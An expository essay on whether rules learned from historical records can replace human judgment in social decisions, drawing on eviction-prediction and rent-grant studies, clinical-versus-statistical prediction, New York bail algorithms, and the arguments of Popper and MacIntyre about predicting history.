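# How far learning from historical records can replace judgment in social decisions

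## Prediction, effect and value: what a social decision has to settle

Governments keep records of the people they serve and the policies they have tried, such as benefit files, court filings, school results, surveys and evaluations of past programs. Learning from these records means fitting a rule to them and then applying it to a case that nobody has decided yet. Statisticians have done this for decades. Machine learning, in which a program finds the rule from many examples, has made it easier, and AI systems built on language models can now use news archives and published studies as well as tables of figures. How much of a public decision can such a rule settle, and how much still needs a person's judgment?

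Records here are data in any form on past people, events and policies. Judgment is a conclusion that a person reaches by weighing considerations rather than by applying a rule fitted to data, and it may concern facts or values. A caseworker who concludes that a tenant will find help elsewhere is judging a fact, and anyone can check in six months whether she was right. A council that puts families with children ahead of single adults is judging a matter of value, which later events cannot confirm or refute in the same way. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses "judgment" more narrowly, to mean working out what each possible outcome is worth. In its example, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment. A model can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank also has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer. The wider sense is more useful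 for government, because officials constantly judge facts, and on those questions a rule learned from records is a direct alternative to their judgment.

### One budget, three questions

Suppose a city with a fixed budget must decide whether to fund grants that pay off tenants' back rent, so that their landlords do not evict them, and which tenants should get one. More tenants will want grants than the city can fund. *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (Humphries, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) reports that five to six percent of American renter households face an eviction case in a typical year, and that about half of those cases end in an eviction order.

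The city has to predict who is likely to lose their home. It also has to estimate what a grant would change. This is a treatment effect, the difference between the outcome with an intervention and the outcome without it. Finally, the city has to decide whose need should count most, which is a question of value. Three invented households show how much the answers to these questions can diverge.

| Household | Chance of eviction without a grant | Chance with a grant | Difference |
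|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| B | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| C | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

A good prediction model ranks A first. But a hundred grants would prevent five evictions among households like A and thirty among households like B, so a city that wanted to prevent as many evictions as possible would serve A last. If A is a mother with a sick child and B is a young man whose parents live across town, many people would still want A to have the money.

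### Who is likely to lose a home

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has tried the predictive part. In *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) used county and state records from 2012 to 2023, with roughly 7,000 facts about each person, to identify the 100 tenants with a recent eviction filing who were most likely to need homelessness services within a year. They chose 100 because the county can help about that many people a month.

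About 2% of all these tenants went on to need such services. This is the base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a group of comparable cases. At that rate, 100 names drawn at random would include about two people who became homeless, whereas the model's lists included about 20.

Vajiac and colleagues counted only holdout data, meaning cases they had kept back while building the model. To test it as of January 2019, for instance, they trained it on data up to that date and then looked at who became homeless over the next twelve months. Without holdout data, the score would mean little, because a model with 7,000 facts per person can easily fit chance patterns in past data that will never recur.

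A common way to score a model on such data is the holdout R², which Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, write as

holdout R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors if one predicts the average for everyone)

A perfect model has a holdout R² of 1, and a model that predicts no better than the average has a holdout R² of 0. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 tenants are evicted. Predicting a 2% chance of eviction for every tenant gives a total squared error of 19.6. A model that reduces the total to 18.6 has a holdout R² of 0.05. Salganik and Edin report that this was the best score for eviction in a contest to predict the lives of several thousand families.

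A holdout R² of 0.05 and a list ten times better than chance can reflect similar predictive performance, although the first sounds hopeless and the second impressive. Suppose 80 of 4,000 tenants become homeless, which is Allegheny's base rate, and a model only puts 100 tenants at 20% risk, ten times that rate, and spreads the remaining risk evenly over everybody else. Its holdout R² would be about 0.04, and it would miss 60 of the 80 people who become homeless. Allegheny's best models also missed most of the people who would need help, finding 22% of them on average.

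The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast that a tenant has a 20% chance of losing her home scores 0.04 if she keeps it and 0.64 if she loses it. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Low scores are easy to get when the event is rare. Giving every tenant in Allegheny a 2% chance scores about 0.02 without using any information about individual tenants, so a Brier score is informative only when compared with the score from forecasting the base rate for everyone.

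Predictions of this sort are useful. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues, 2024) found in a simulation that caseworkers who followed risk scores reached more eviction-prone properties in the same time than those who went by neighborhood or by a building's recent evictions. But reaching a tenant doesn't necessarily help her. Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data what would have happened to the same people with or without aid.

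### What a grant would change

To measure the grant's effect, the city needs to compare two groups whose only systematic difference is the grant. A randomized trial creates such groups by assigning the intervention by chance. *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) reports such a trial in Santa Clara County, California, where a program had more applicants than it could fund. Applicants answered a questionnaire that scored their risk from 0 to 29. Those scoring above 13 could all get help, those below 8 could not, and a computerized lottery decided for those in between.

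Among people who enrolled before the pandemic, 4.1% of those who lost the draw appeared in the county's homelessness records within six months, compared with 0.9% of those who won. The odds of winning varied by agency and month, and the difference was 3.8 percentage points after Phillips and Sullivan adjusted for this. The trial also relied on the judgment of caseworkers, who recorded before each draw whether they expected the applicant to find similar help elsewhere. It took only applicants they thought would not. They were mostly right, since only 12% of those who lost the draw got such help.

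Researchers often compare effects on different outcomes by restating them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies from person to person. For a yes-or-no outcome that happens to 4.1% of people, one SD is about 20 percentage points, so the Santa Clara effect is roughly 0.19 SD. Researchers can then compare it with the effect of a tutoring scheme on test scores. The comparison needs care, because 0.19 SD would usually be considered a modest effect, but in this group it amounted to most of the homelessness.

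A program's effect is much harder to estimate from records when no lottery decided who took part. Since 2021 Los Angeles County has used a predictive model to find people at high risk of homelessness, and has offered them money and a caseworker. In the pilot phase, staff tried to contact 1,620 people and enrolled 335. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 18 months 1.8% of those enrolled entered interim housing or had contact with street outreach teams, compared with 6.2% of the others after statistical adjustment. The paper rightly does not call this difference an effect, because the people whom staff could reach and who agreed to enroll may have differed from the rest in ways the records do not cover, such as whether they were already in eviction proceedings. The county's own randomized trial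 should give results in 2027.

The city has reason to run the trial rather than assume that those at highest risk gain most. Humphries and colleagues found from landlords' rent ledgers that landlords tend to wait two or three months before filing for eviction, partly to see whether the tenant recovers. By the time they file, most of the tenants are unlikely to pay much in future. Only about 15% of evicted tenants would have paid at least ten of the next twelve months' rent. For the others, as for household A, a single grant may do little more than delay eviction. However, these are estimates from a model of landlords' behavior, and the Santa Clara trial does not clearly bear them out. Phillips and Sullivan found no statistically significant difference in effect between higher- and lower-risk applicants, and the grants did more for people who had been homeless before. But the trial was small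 for this comparison and left out applicants with the highest scores. *Emergency Financial Assistance*, a 2026 brief from J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized evaluations, still lists the best way to target such grants as a question for further research.

The evidence is better in other settings, and the results vary. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analyzed an experiment with over 53,000 New York college students, some of whom received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid. In the first year, the reminders raised on-time filing from 37% to 43%. Prioritizing the students least likely to file, who seemed to need reminders most, worked very poorly. The best targets were students with a middling likelihood of filing, who needed only a reminder. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025)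 describes a case in unemployment insurance where the predicted length of a person's unemployment was in general unrelated to how much that person gained from help.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, analyzed five randomized trials, on subjects ranging from grants for very poor Indian families to class sizes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain somewhat more, though with wide uncertainty, and in a job-training trial the estimated gain did not vary with risk. Targeting by estimated effect clearly beat targeting by risk only in the class-size trial. When Sharma and Wilder also used outcomes that no official could know in advance to estimate effects, targeting by effect did better in all five. A city would therefore do better to target by effect if it could estimate effects well,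 but most trials are too small, or record too little about each person, to allow this.

### Whose need should count

Even if the city knew every figure in the table of households, it would still have to choose which household to help. Das (2021), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, takes from the political theorist Jon Elster three principles that institutions use to ration scarce goods. The first gives priority to whoever is worst off beforehand, as most American homelessness services do, which here means household A. The second favors whoever will be best off afterwards, as some selective schools do, which means C. The third favors whoever will gain the most, as battlefield medicine does, which means B. Das does not think any of them is best everywhere. Transplant systems commonly put the sickest patients first, even where healthier patients might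 benefit more from the organ, because people do not want to live in a society that could abandon them.

Arithmetic can make such a preference more precise. Sharma and Wilder asked how strongly an official would have to favor the worst-off before targeting by risk became the better policy. Where targeting by effect worked at all, the official usually had to give a person at the 75th percentile of risk at least four and a half times the weight of a person at the 25th. Officials may disagree about whether that ratio is absurd or about right.

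The earlier question of whether to fund the grants at all also depends on values. Phillips and Sullivan estimate $2.47 of benefits for each net dollar of public cost. The benefits include the money to the tenant, savings to the landlord and a reduction in violent crime extrapolated from earlier research. The benefits still exceed the cost if either the tenant's gain or the reduction in crime is left out, but not if both are. The choice of outcome matters too, because a family that ends up on a relative's floor does not appear in the shelter records that both Allegheny and Santa Clara relied on.

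### Three views and the questions that divide them

There are three broad views on how far records can replace judgment. The first is that rules learned from records beat experts, so a city that leaves its list to caseworkers or a queue gets worse results than it could. The second is that a society's past is a poor guide to its future, because people, institutions and circumstances change in ways that old data do not contain. The third is that even a perfect forecast would leave the main question unanswered, because records show what people did and what happened to them, and nobody can infer from that what a society should want.

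Much of the disagreement between the first two depends on what causes forecast error. Larger registers will raise the score of 0.05 for eviction if it is low because the data cover too few families and too few facts about each, but not if it is low because of chance events that no survey could have recorded. Past results may also not apply to the case at hand. DeFusco, Humphries and colleagues (2024) found that rent aid assigned by lottery during the pandemic had little effect on housing stability, whereas the Santa Clara grants had sharply cut homelessness among people who enrolled just before the pandemic. Where nobody has run a trial, can a model that predicts well also be used to estimate what an intervention would do?

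The third view raises a different question, which is who chooses the goal. It could be elected officials, the agency, the engineers who pick the outcome to predict, or the tenants themselves. Finally, all sides need to agree on what human performance to compare a model with. Allegheny's model found 20 future homeless people per 100 names. It looks superb next to an imitation of the county's waiting list, which found 3. But a rule that anyone could apply by hand, starting with the tenants who had most recently been homeless, found 15. Neither comparison shows how well an experienced caseworker would do, with or without the model's list.

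## The case for rules learned from records over expert judgment

Researchers have compared experts with rules since the 1920s, and the experts have seldom done better. People who want rules to make more decisions base their case on these comparisons. Somebody must decide who gets a rent grant or who waits for trial in jail, so they argue that even a mediocre rule is an improvement if it does better than the person who would otherwise decide.

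The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for admitting graduate students by formula. The formula's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee's own judgments. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so the formula accounted for about 16% of the variation in ratings and the committee for 4%. A dean objected that "twice nothing is nothing." In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes answered that 16% is better than 4%, and asked why anyone thought the other 84% was predictable at all.

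### A century of contests

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to find out which prisoners would offend again after release. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offense and whether he had ever held a job, and gave him a point for each fact in his favor. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did.

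Burgess compared his score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time for the psychiatrists and 86% for the score. Predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time for the psychiatrists and 51% for the score. The score therefore only about matched whichever psychiatrist was better at each kind of prediction. But it produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists marked some as uncertain.

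*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes this as the earliest of the studies that Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" Meehl meant the informal judgment of any specialist. He compared experts with formulas only on questions that had a short list of possible answers, required both to use the same information, and judged them by how often each was right over many cases. He concluded that under these conditions the formula would never do worse than the expert, but he thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

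Later reviews support him, though less strongly than his reputation suggests. William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons in 2000. By Recht's summary, the formula was ahead by at least about five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were within that margin in 48%, and the expert was clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, the shares were 52%, 38% and 10%. Experts therefore matched or beat the formula about half the time. But a formula costs almost nothing to run once written, so even a tie is a reason to use it.

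### Why crude formulas do so well

Dawes showed that the weight a formula gives each fact hardly matters, so the formula can beat human judges without ideal weights. He and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, compared human judges with several formulas on the same cases. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the actual outcomes.

| What they predicted | Human judges | Formula that imitates the judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on holdout data |
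|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The equal-weights formula puts every fact on a common scale and adds them up. It did better than the judges in all four rows, and better than a formula with weights fitted to data in three of them. A formula with random weights, where only the direction of each fact's effect (whether it raises or lowers the prediction) was chosen sensibly, did about as well as the formula that imitated the judges.

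Equal weights can predict as well as fitted ones because, when all the facts are scored so that higher values predict a higher outcome, changing their weights barely changes the ranking. If X and Y are unrelated facts on a common scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Fitted weights also pick up accidents of the sample, and Dawes estimated that fitting needs 15 or 20 cases per fact to be worthwhile. Fitted weights easily beat equal weights in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores, but lost to them in the study of grades, which had 90 students and ten facts about each.

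The table is weaker evidence against experts than it looks. Graduate students made the grade predictions, and the comparison with a real admissions committee covered only 23 students. The trained professionals in the table are the 29 clinical psychologists in the diagnosis row. Five of them beat equal weights, and none beat the fitted formula.

Formulas still need experts to choose which facts to collect and to judge whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes thought people were very good at this, but they are bad at combining the facts. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used their recorded observations did.

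Denver used the same division of labor in the 1970s, when its police wanted a new bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should and should not do, had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those points, and weighted the points equally because nobody could agree on the weights. The city council accepted the highest-scoring bullet, which stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to cause serious injury.

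The column for the imitation formula holds the main clue to where experts go wrong. The formula contains nothing except the judges' own habits, yet it predicts better than they do. It always gives the same answer to the same facts, and the judges don't. The cost of this inconsistency is easy to calculate. Take a group of cases that look identical in the records, in which the outcome occurs at a rate q. A forecaster gives a case the probability p. If the choice of p has nothing to do with which of these cases turn out badly, the expected Brier score is

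q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only if p equals q, the group's rate. Suppose that 30% of a group of defendants miss their court date. A rule that gives each of them 30% scores 0.21. A judge who gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, depending on how tired he is or how they are dressed, scores 0.25, which is worse.

But if the defendants the judge put at 10% missed court 10% of the time, and the others 50%, his score would fall to 0.17 and he would beat the rule. Whether experts should be free to depart from a rule therefore depends on whether their departures add information about the outcome.

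### Forecasts about whole societies

Meehl's contests were about individual people, for whom there are many similar cases to learn from. Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, tested experts on questions about countries. In the 1980s he noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. He collected economic and political predictions that events could confirm or refute, from an ever wider range of experts, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) sums up the finding by saying that the specialists were barely more accurate than chimps throwing darts.

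Poor forecasts by experts support the case for rules only if rules do better on the same questions. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison. Teams of social scientists received past data on subjects such as political polarization, life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts and racial bias, and were asked for monthly forecasts for the next year. In the first of two tournaments, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. Teams could revise their forecasts six months later using new data.

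On average, the scientists were no more accurate than the pooled forecasts of 802 members of the public or three simple models: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which predicts that next month will look like this month. The scientists who did better tended to know the subject, work across disciplines, start from past data and use simple models.

That tie is weaker evidence for rules than Meehl's, and a random walk learns little from the records anyway. Experts did worse in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022). Across five studies, 640 behavioral scientists predicted the results of experiments. Their predictions were no better than simple assumptions, such as that an intervention has no effect, and were often worse, because they consistently overestimated how well interventions work. A city that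 asks such experts whether a new program will succeed should expect their answers to be too optimistic.

But Tetlock's specialists were not the best human forecasters available. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies funded five university groups to forecast hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea, and scored their forecasts by Brier score. Members of one group, the Good Judgment Project, explain in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2023) that they had no statistical model for most of the questions, so they looked for ways to get better forecasts out of volunteers, and found several. The best volunteers became known as superforecasters. Nobody had a fitted rule for most of the questions, so the choice at the time was between good and bad human judgment. Specialized AI forecasters now score about as well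 as superforecasters.

### Bail in New York

The studies of admissions and hiring have a flaw that favors the formula. Faculty could rate only the students the committee had admitted. Because the committee had thought well of all of them, its own ratings of them varied little, and that alone lowers the correlation between its ratings and the faculty's. The comparison also leaves out any applicants the committee was right to reject.

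*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known modern test of rules against experts, takes this problem seriously. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, this decision depends on a prediction. In New York, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to return to court. In the study's New York results, "crime" means that failure, so the headline figures are less dramatic than they sound.

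Kleinberg and colleagues used data on 758,027 defendants who came before New York City judges between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. The model used the defendant's age, current charge and past record, including earlier missed court dates, but not race. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. Judges also released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked as the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

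Perhaps the judges knew the risk and thought jail too harsh. To rule this out, one would want to let the model decide and count the results, but nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem: the outcome, which machine learning researchers call the label, exists only for cases that earlier officials selected. Suppose judges jail every young man with a gang tattoo, and the records do not mention tattoos. The release data will then include only young men without tattoos, and a model trained on it will rate young men as a group as safer than they are.

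Outcomes are known only for released defendants, but differences in leniency between judges offer a way around this problem. Within one courthouse, on the same weekday in the same month, a defendant's judge depends on who is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, so the outcomes are known for most of a typical caseload. The next most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates.

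Kleinberg and colleagues then took the defendants whom the lenient judges had released and counted the riskiest, by the model's ranking, as jailed until the jailing rate had risen by the same 6.6 percentage points. Missed court dates fell by 20.1%, about twice the 9.9% reduction under the stricter judges. The model could match that 9.9% by jailing only 2.8 points more than the lenient judges did. Every defendant in this exercise had been released, so the outcomes were all known. The comparison assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at seeing risks missing from the records, and the checks showed no sign that they are.

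The better-known figures come from a simulation in which the model decides every case and releases some people whom the judges jailed. Missed court dates fall by up to 24.7% with the same share of people in jail, or the share in jail falls by up to 41.9% with no more missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that the people judges had jailed would have behaved like similar people judges had released, which could be wrong because of the tattoo problem. So they also tested a worst case, in which the lenient judges had been right about everyone they jailed. Missed court dates would then still fall by roughly 14%, or jailing by roughly 19%, about 58% and 44% of the original reductions, respectively.

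Ranking people by the risk of a missed court date would also have reduced arrests for violent crime, by 15% at the same release rate. Black and Hispanic people would have made up 90.1% of those jailed under the model, against 88.9% under the judges, and requiring the model to match the judges' proportions barely reduced its gains. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 urban counties, where the outcome included new arrests, the gains were smaller but still large, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% less jailing. Bail decisions suit this kind of model because the law names the outcome to predict. Sentencing decisions also have to reflect things like remorse, which the records do not measure.

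### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection to rules. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain Professor Glotz will go to the movies on a Friday. A person who knows that Glotz has just broken his leg would put the chance near zero, and would be right. Officials who have met a tenant or defendant often feel that they, too, know something the formula leaves out.

Meehl accepted that such knowledge exists, but replied that someone can record each time an expert says "this one is different" and count how often the expert is right. If these exceptions prove less accurate than the table's predictions, the expert should stop making them.

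The New York data allow a version of this test. Kleinberg and colleagues built another model, which predicted what the judge would decide rather than what the defendant would do. When a real judge departs from this model's prediction, something outside the records must have influenced him. If that something is useful information, like the broken leg, real judges should do better than the model, but they did worse. Jailing the additional 6.6 percentage points of defendants in the order the model suggested would have reduced missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with the 9.9% that the real judges achieved. Models of individual judges also did better than the judges themselves, so the advantage does not come merely from averaging many opinions. This repeats Dawes's result about clinicians with far more cases and a real decision.

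A more direct test is to examine how judges do when they overrule a risk score they have been given. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% made overrides that did not reduce accuracy, and a blanket ban would stop those too. A court could tell the two groups apart by keeping Meehl's tally for each judge, although a judge who rarely overrides might need years to build up a record long enough to be informative.

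### What happens when courts adopt a score

The simulated gains assume that judges always follow the model's recommendations, but real judges respond in more complicated ways. In a 1981 Philadelphia experiment, researchers gave eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, bail guidelines based on predicted risk and compared 1,920 cases across the two groups. Kleinberg and colleagues report that judges with the guidelines released more of the lowest-risk defendants and fewer of the highest-risk ones. They take this as evidence that the judges had been misjudging risk, since judges who already weighed everything correctly would have had no reason to change.

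*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) suggests another reason judges might follow a score. In Kentucky, judges received an explicit recommendation in some bail cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. This pattern fits judges who want protection from blame, since they can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a violent crime. A judge may therefore follow a score without learning anything from it, and whoever sets the cutoff for "low risk" has considerable power over who goes to jail.

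Neither study shows how much of the 24.7% gain a court would get in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only experimental pilots could settle this. The gain will be smaller than in the simulation if most judges override the rule badly, but it could be larger if they override it only in the rare case where they know something decisive.

People can also trust a model too much. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (2020) studied forecasters who received predictions from a model about as accurate as people were. Those who could tell when the model would help were largely the people who already forecast well, and overconfidence in the algorithm could make forecasts worse. Recht worries that officials who routinely defer to a model will eventually lose the expertise they would need to correct it. That would be a problem for Dawes's division of labor, which still needs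 people who know which facts matter.

### Complicated scores and simple ones

COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses over 130 variables and a secret formula. According to *Psychological AI* (2023), COMPAS predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Critics often cite such findings to argue against using algorithms in court.

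These results are good evidence against buying COMPAS but much weaker evidence against rules, because the test used online workers instead of the judges who decide bail. Simple formulas have matched or beaten elaborate procedures since Burgess's point system. In one study that Dawes discusses, 43 bank loan officers predicted which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74% of the time on average, while ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time.

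Machine learning improves on older methods when data are plentiful. In New York, its gains were 25% larger than those of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Logistic regression would therefore have delivered four-fifths of the benefit, in a form that a defendant's lawyer could inspect more easily.

### Winning on average

Recht accepts that rules win these contests but thinks the terms of comparison determine the result in advance. If both sides must use the same machine-readable facts and only the average score counts, the best answer for each case is the rate among similar cases, which is what statisticians calculate. He calls this "metrical determinism." But a defendant cares about his own case, and a good judge or doctor may consider benefits to the individual that no score includes.

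The objection has less force for a public agency than for a family doctor, because a county that can help a hundred tenants a month is responsible for the total number who lose their homes. Recht's remark that rules win "almost by definition" goes further than the mathematics, which proves only that nobody using just the recorded facts can beat the true rates. A person who knows something more might still beat rates estimated from old records, but the bail studies found that most judges in those courts did not.

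Recorded rates also go out of date. Recht notes that medical risk assessments can stay in use unchanged for decades, although they lose their value within a few years. Kleinberg and colleagues tested their bail model on later cases by training it on data up to 2012 and applying it to the first five months of 2013. Its advantage over the judges was at least as large as before, but a court might keep such a rule for ten years, much longer than the test covered.

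## The case that society's future cannot be read from its past

A rule learned from records works only while new cases resemble the old ones. Skeptics have long argued that societies do not repeat themselves this way and that better data would not help. Most of their arguments hold only for some kinds of forecast, so it matters which forecasts each argument rules out.

### Popper on discoveries nobody has made yet

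The philosopher Karl Popper gave the most ambitious argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By historicism he meant the belief that history follows laws toward a fixed end, as in Marx's account of capitalism giving way to socialism, so that social scientists can foretell the next stage. His refutation is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
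3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

The first premise is hard to deny, but "strongly" can describe very different degrees of influence. Nobody in 1935 could have foreseen streptomycin, the first antibiotic that worked against tuberculosis. A forecaster who extended the trend would still have correctly predicted that American deaths from the disease would keep falling, as they had for decades, but would have been wrong about how fast. Hardly any discovery will affect who falls behind on the rent next month.

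Popper thought the second premise convincing in itself, because anyone who could anticipate today what we will know only tomorrow would already know it. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that he accepted this was not a proof. He later published what he considered a proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. A bigger machine might predict the results of a smaller one, but society would then contain the bigger machine, whose results nobody could predict.

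Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then nobody has it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. A professor could argue in the same way that his students will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The article grants that there will almost certainly be unexpected discoveries. Popper therefore has strong evidence for his premise, but not the logical proof he wanted. That evidence comes from the past, since we expect unforeseen discoveries to keep changing history because they have done so before.

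People can also foresee a discovery without being able to make it. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television but had no idea how to build a set. A forecaster can give a 30% chance of an HIV vaccine within five years without knowing what will be in it.

Popper accepted some social predictions. He thought economists could test their theories by predicting what would happen under stated conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that predictions in natural science normally take this conditional form too. Astronomers can predict an eclipse without stating conditions only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and modern society is none of these. He also warned against treating trends as laws, since a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change.

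By that standard, some parts of social life are much closer to eclipses than to revolutions. A big city's courts hear thousands of similar bail cases under rules that change slowly, and whether a defendant turns up does not depend on discoveries in physics. Popper himself advised governments to pursue one specific goal at a time, so that officials could notice and correct unintended effects. A randomized trial of rent grants fits that advice well.

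### MacIntyre on inventions, choices, rivals and accidents

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre adopted Popper's point about inventions and added three more sources of unpredictability. He was challenging the authority of managers and civil servants, which he thought rested on a claim to know laws of social behavior that no social scientist had found.

MacIntyre borrowed an example from Popper to argue that radically new inventions cannot be predicted. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is, and by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, he invents it himself. The argument applies only to radically new ideas. Jules Verne could foresee flying machines because he already knew about birds and machines. The argument rules out forecasting what a radically new idea will be, along with whatever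 depends on its details. It does not rule out forecasting how often discoveries come, and MacIntyre accepts that putting more scientists on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely.

MacIntyre went further and argued that logic makes the future of mathematics unpredictable. Alonzo Church had proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre concluded that no program could pick out even some of the unproved statements that mathematicians would prove within ten years. This doesn't follow, because Church only ruled out a program that gives the right answer about every statement. A program can still be right about many of them, or give accurate odds that someone will solve a particular problem.

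MacIntyre's next source of unpredictability is the choices people have not made yet. I cannot predict a decision that I am still weighing. An observer might predict it, but he has undecided choices of his own, and these may affect mine. A county that forecasts next year's evictions before settling its budget for rent grants is in the observer's position. It cannot give one unconditional forecast, but it can forecast evictions under each budget it might adopt. An observer who has no influence on the outcome does not have this problem.

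Rivals are harder to predict because they hide their plans while trying to guess each other's. They may be playing several games at once, and often nobody knows at the start who all the players are. MacIntyre mentions a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg that a moderately good player can win for the Confederates, although Robert E. Lee, surely a better general, lost. The player knows which units will fight and where, while Lee did not even know that he was about to fight the battle. Rivalry can also corrupt the records. MacIntyre describes a 1968 computer simulation of the Vietnam War that relied on official American figures, which the military had systematically falsified. The Tet offensive then proved the simulation's predictions wrong. Records can't be expected to reveal the date of a surprise attack, but they may be more useful for predicting which tenants will fall behind on the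 rent, because those tenants are usually not trying to outwit the county.

The last source of unpredictability is accident. Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo and left command to Marshal Ney, who had four horses shot from under him and sent in the Imperial Guard two hours late. No battle plan allows for such accidents. But accidents that affect many people independently largely cancel out in the total, so an insurer can estimate the number of car crashes next year without foreseeing any one of them.

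MacIntyre allows for a good deal of predictability. People keep to schedules, nature constrains them, and social life has regularities that hold "characteristically and for the most part". One of his examples, that the suicide rate rises sharply around Christmas, is wrong at least for the United States, where death records show that December usually has one of the lowest rates of the year. Anyone who checks those records can correct his impression.

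His evidence against economists also helps the case for simple rules based on the recent past. He cites D.J.C. Smyth and J.C.K. Ash, who found in 1975 that sophisticated forecasts for the OECD, a group of rich countries, had done worse than the crude assumptions that growth would match its average over the last ten years and that inflation over the next six months would resemble inflation over the last six.

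In an earlier paper, *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre had concluded, more harshly, that any attempt at scientific explanation in the social sciences is bound to fail. Morrison (1972) rejected this position in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, replying that it would leave no social science at all. The regularities MacIntyre accepts in *After Virtue* partly meet her objection.

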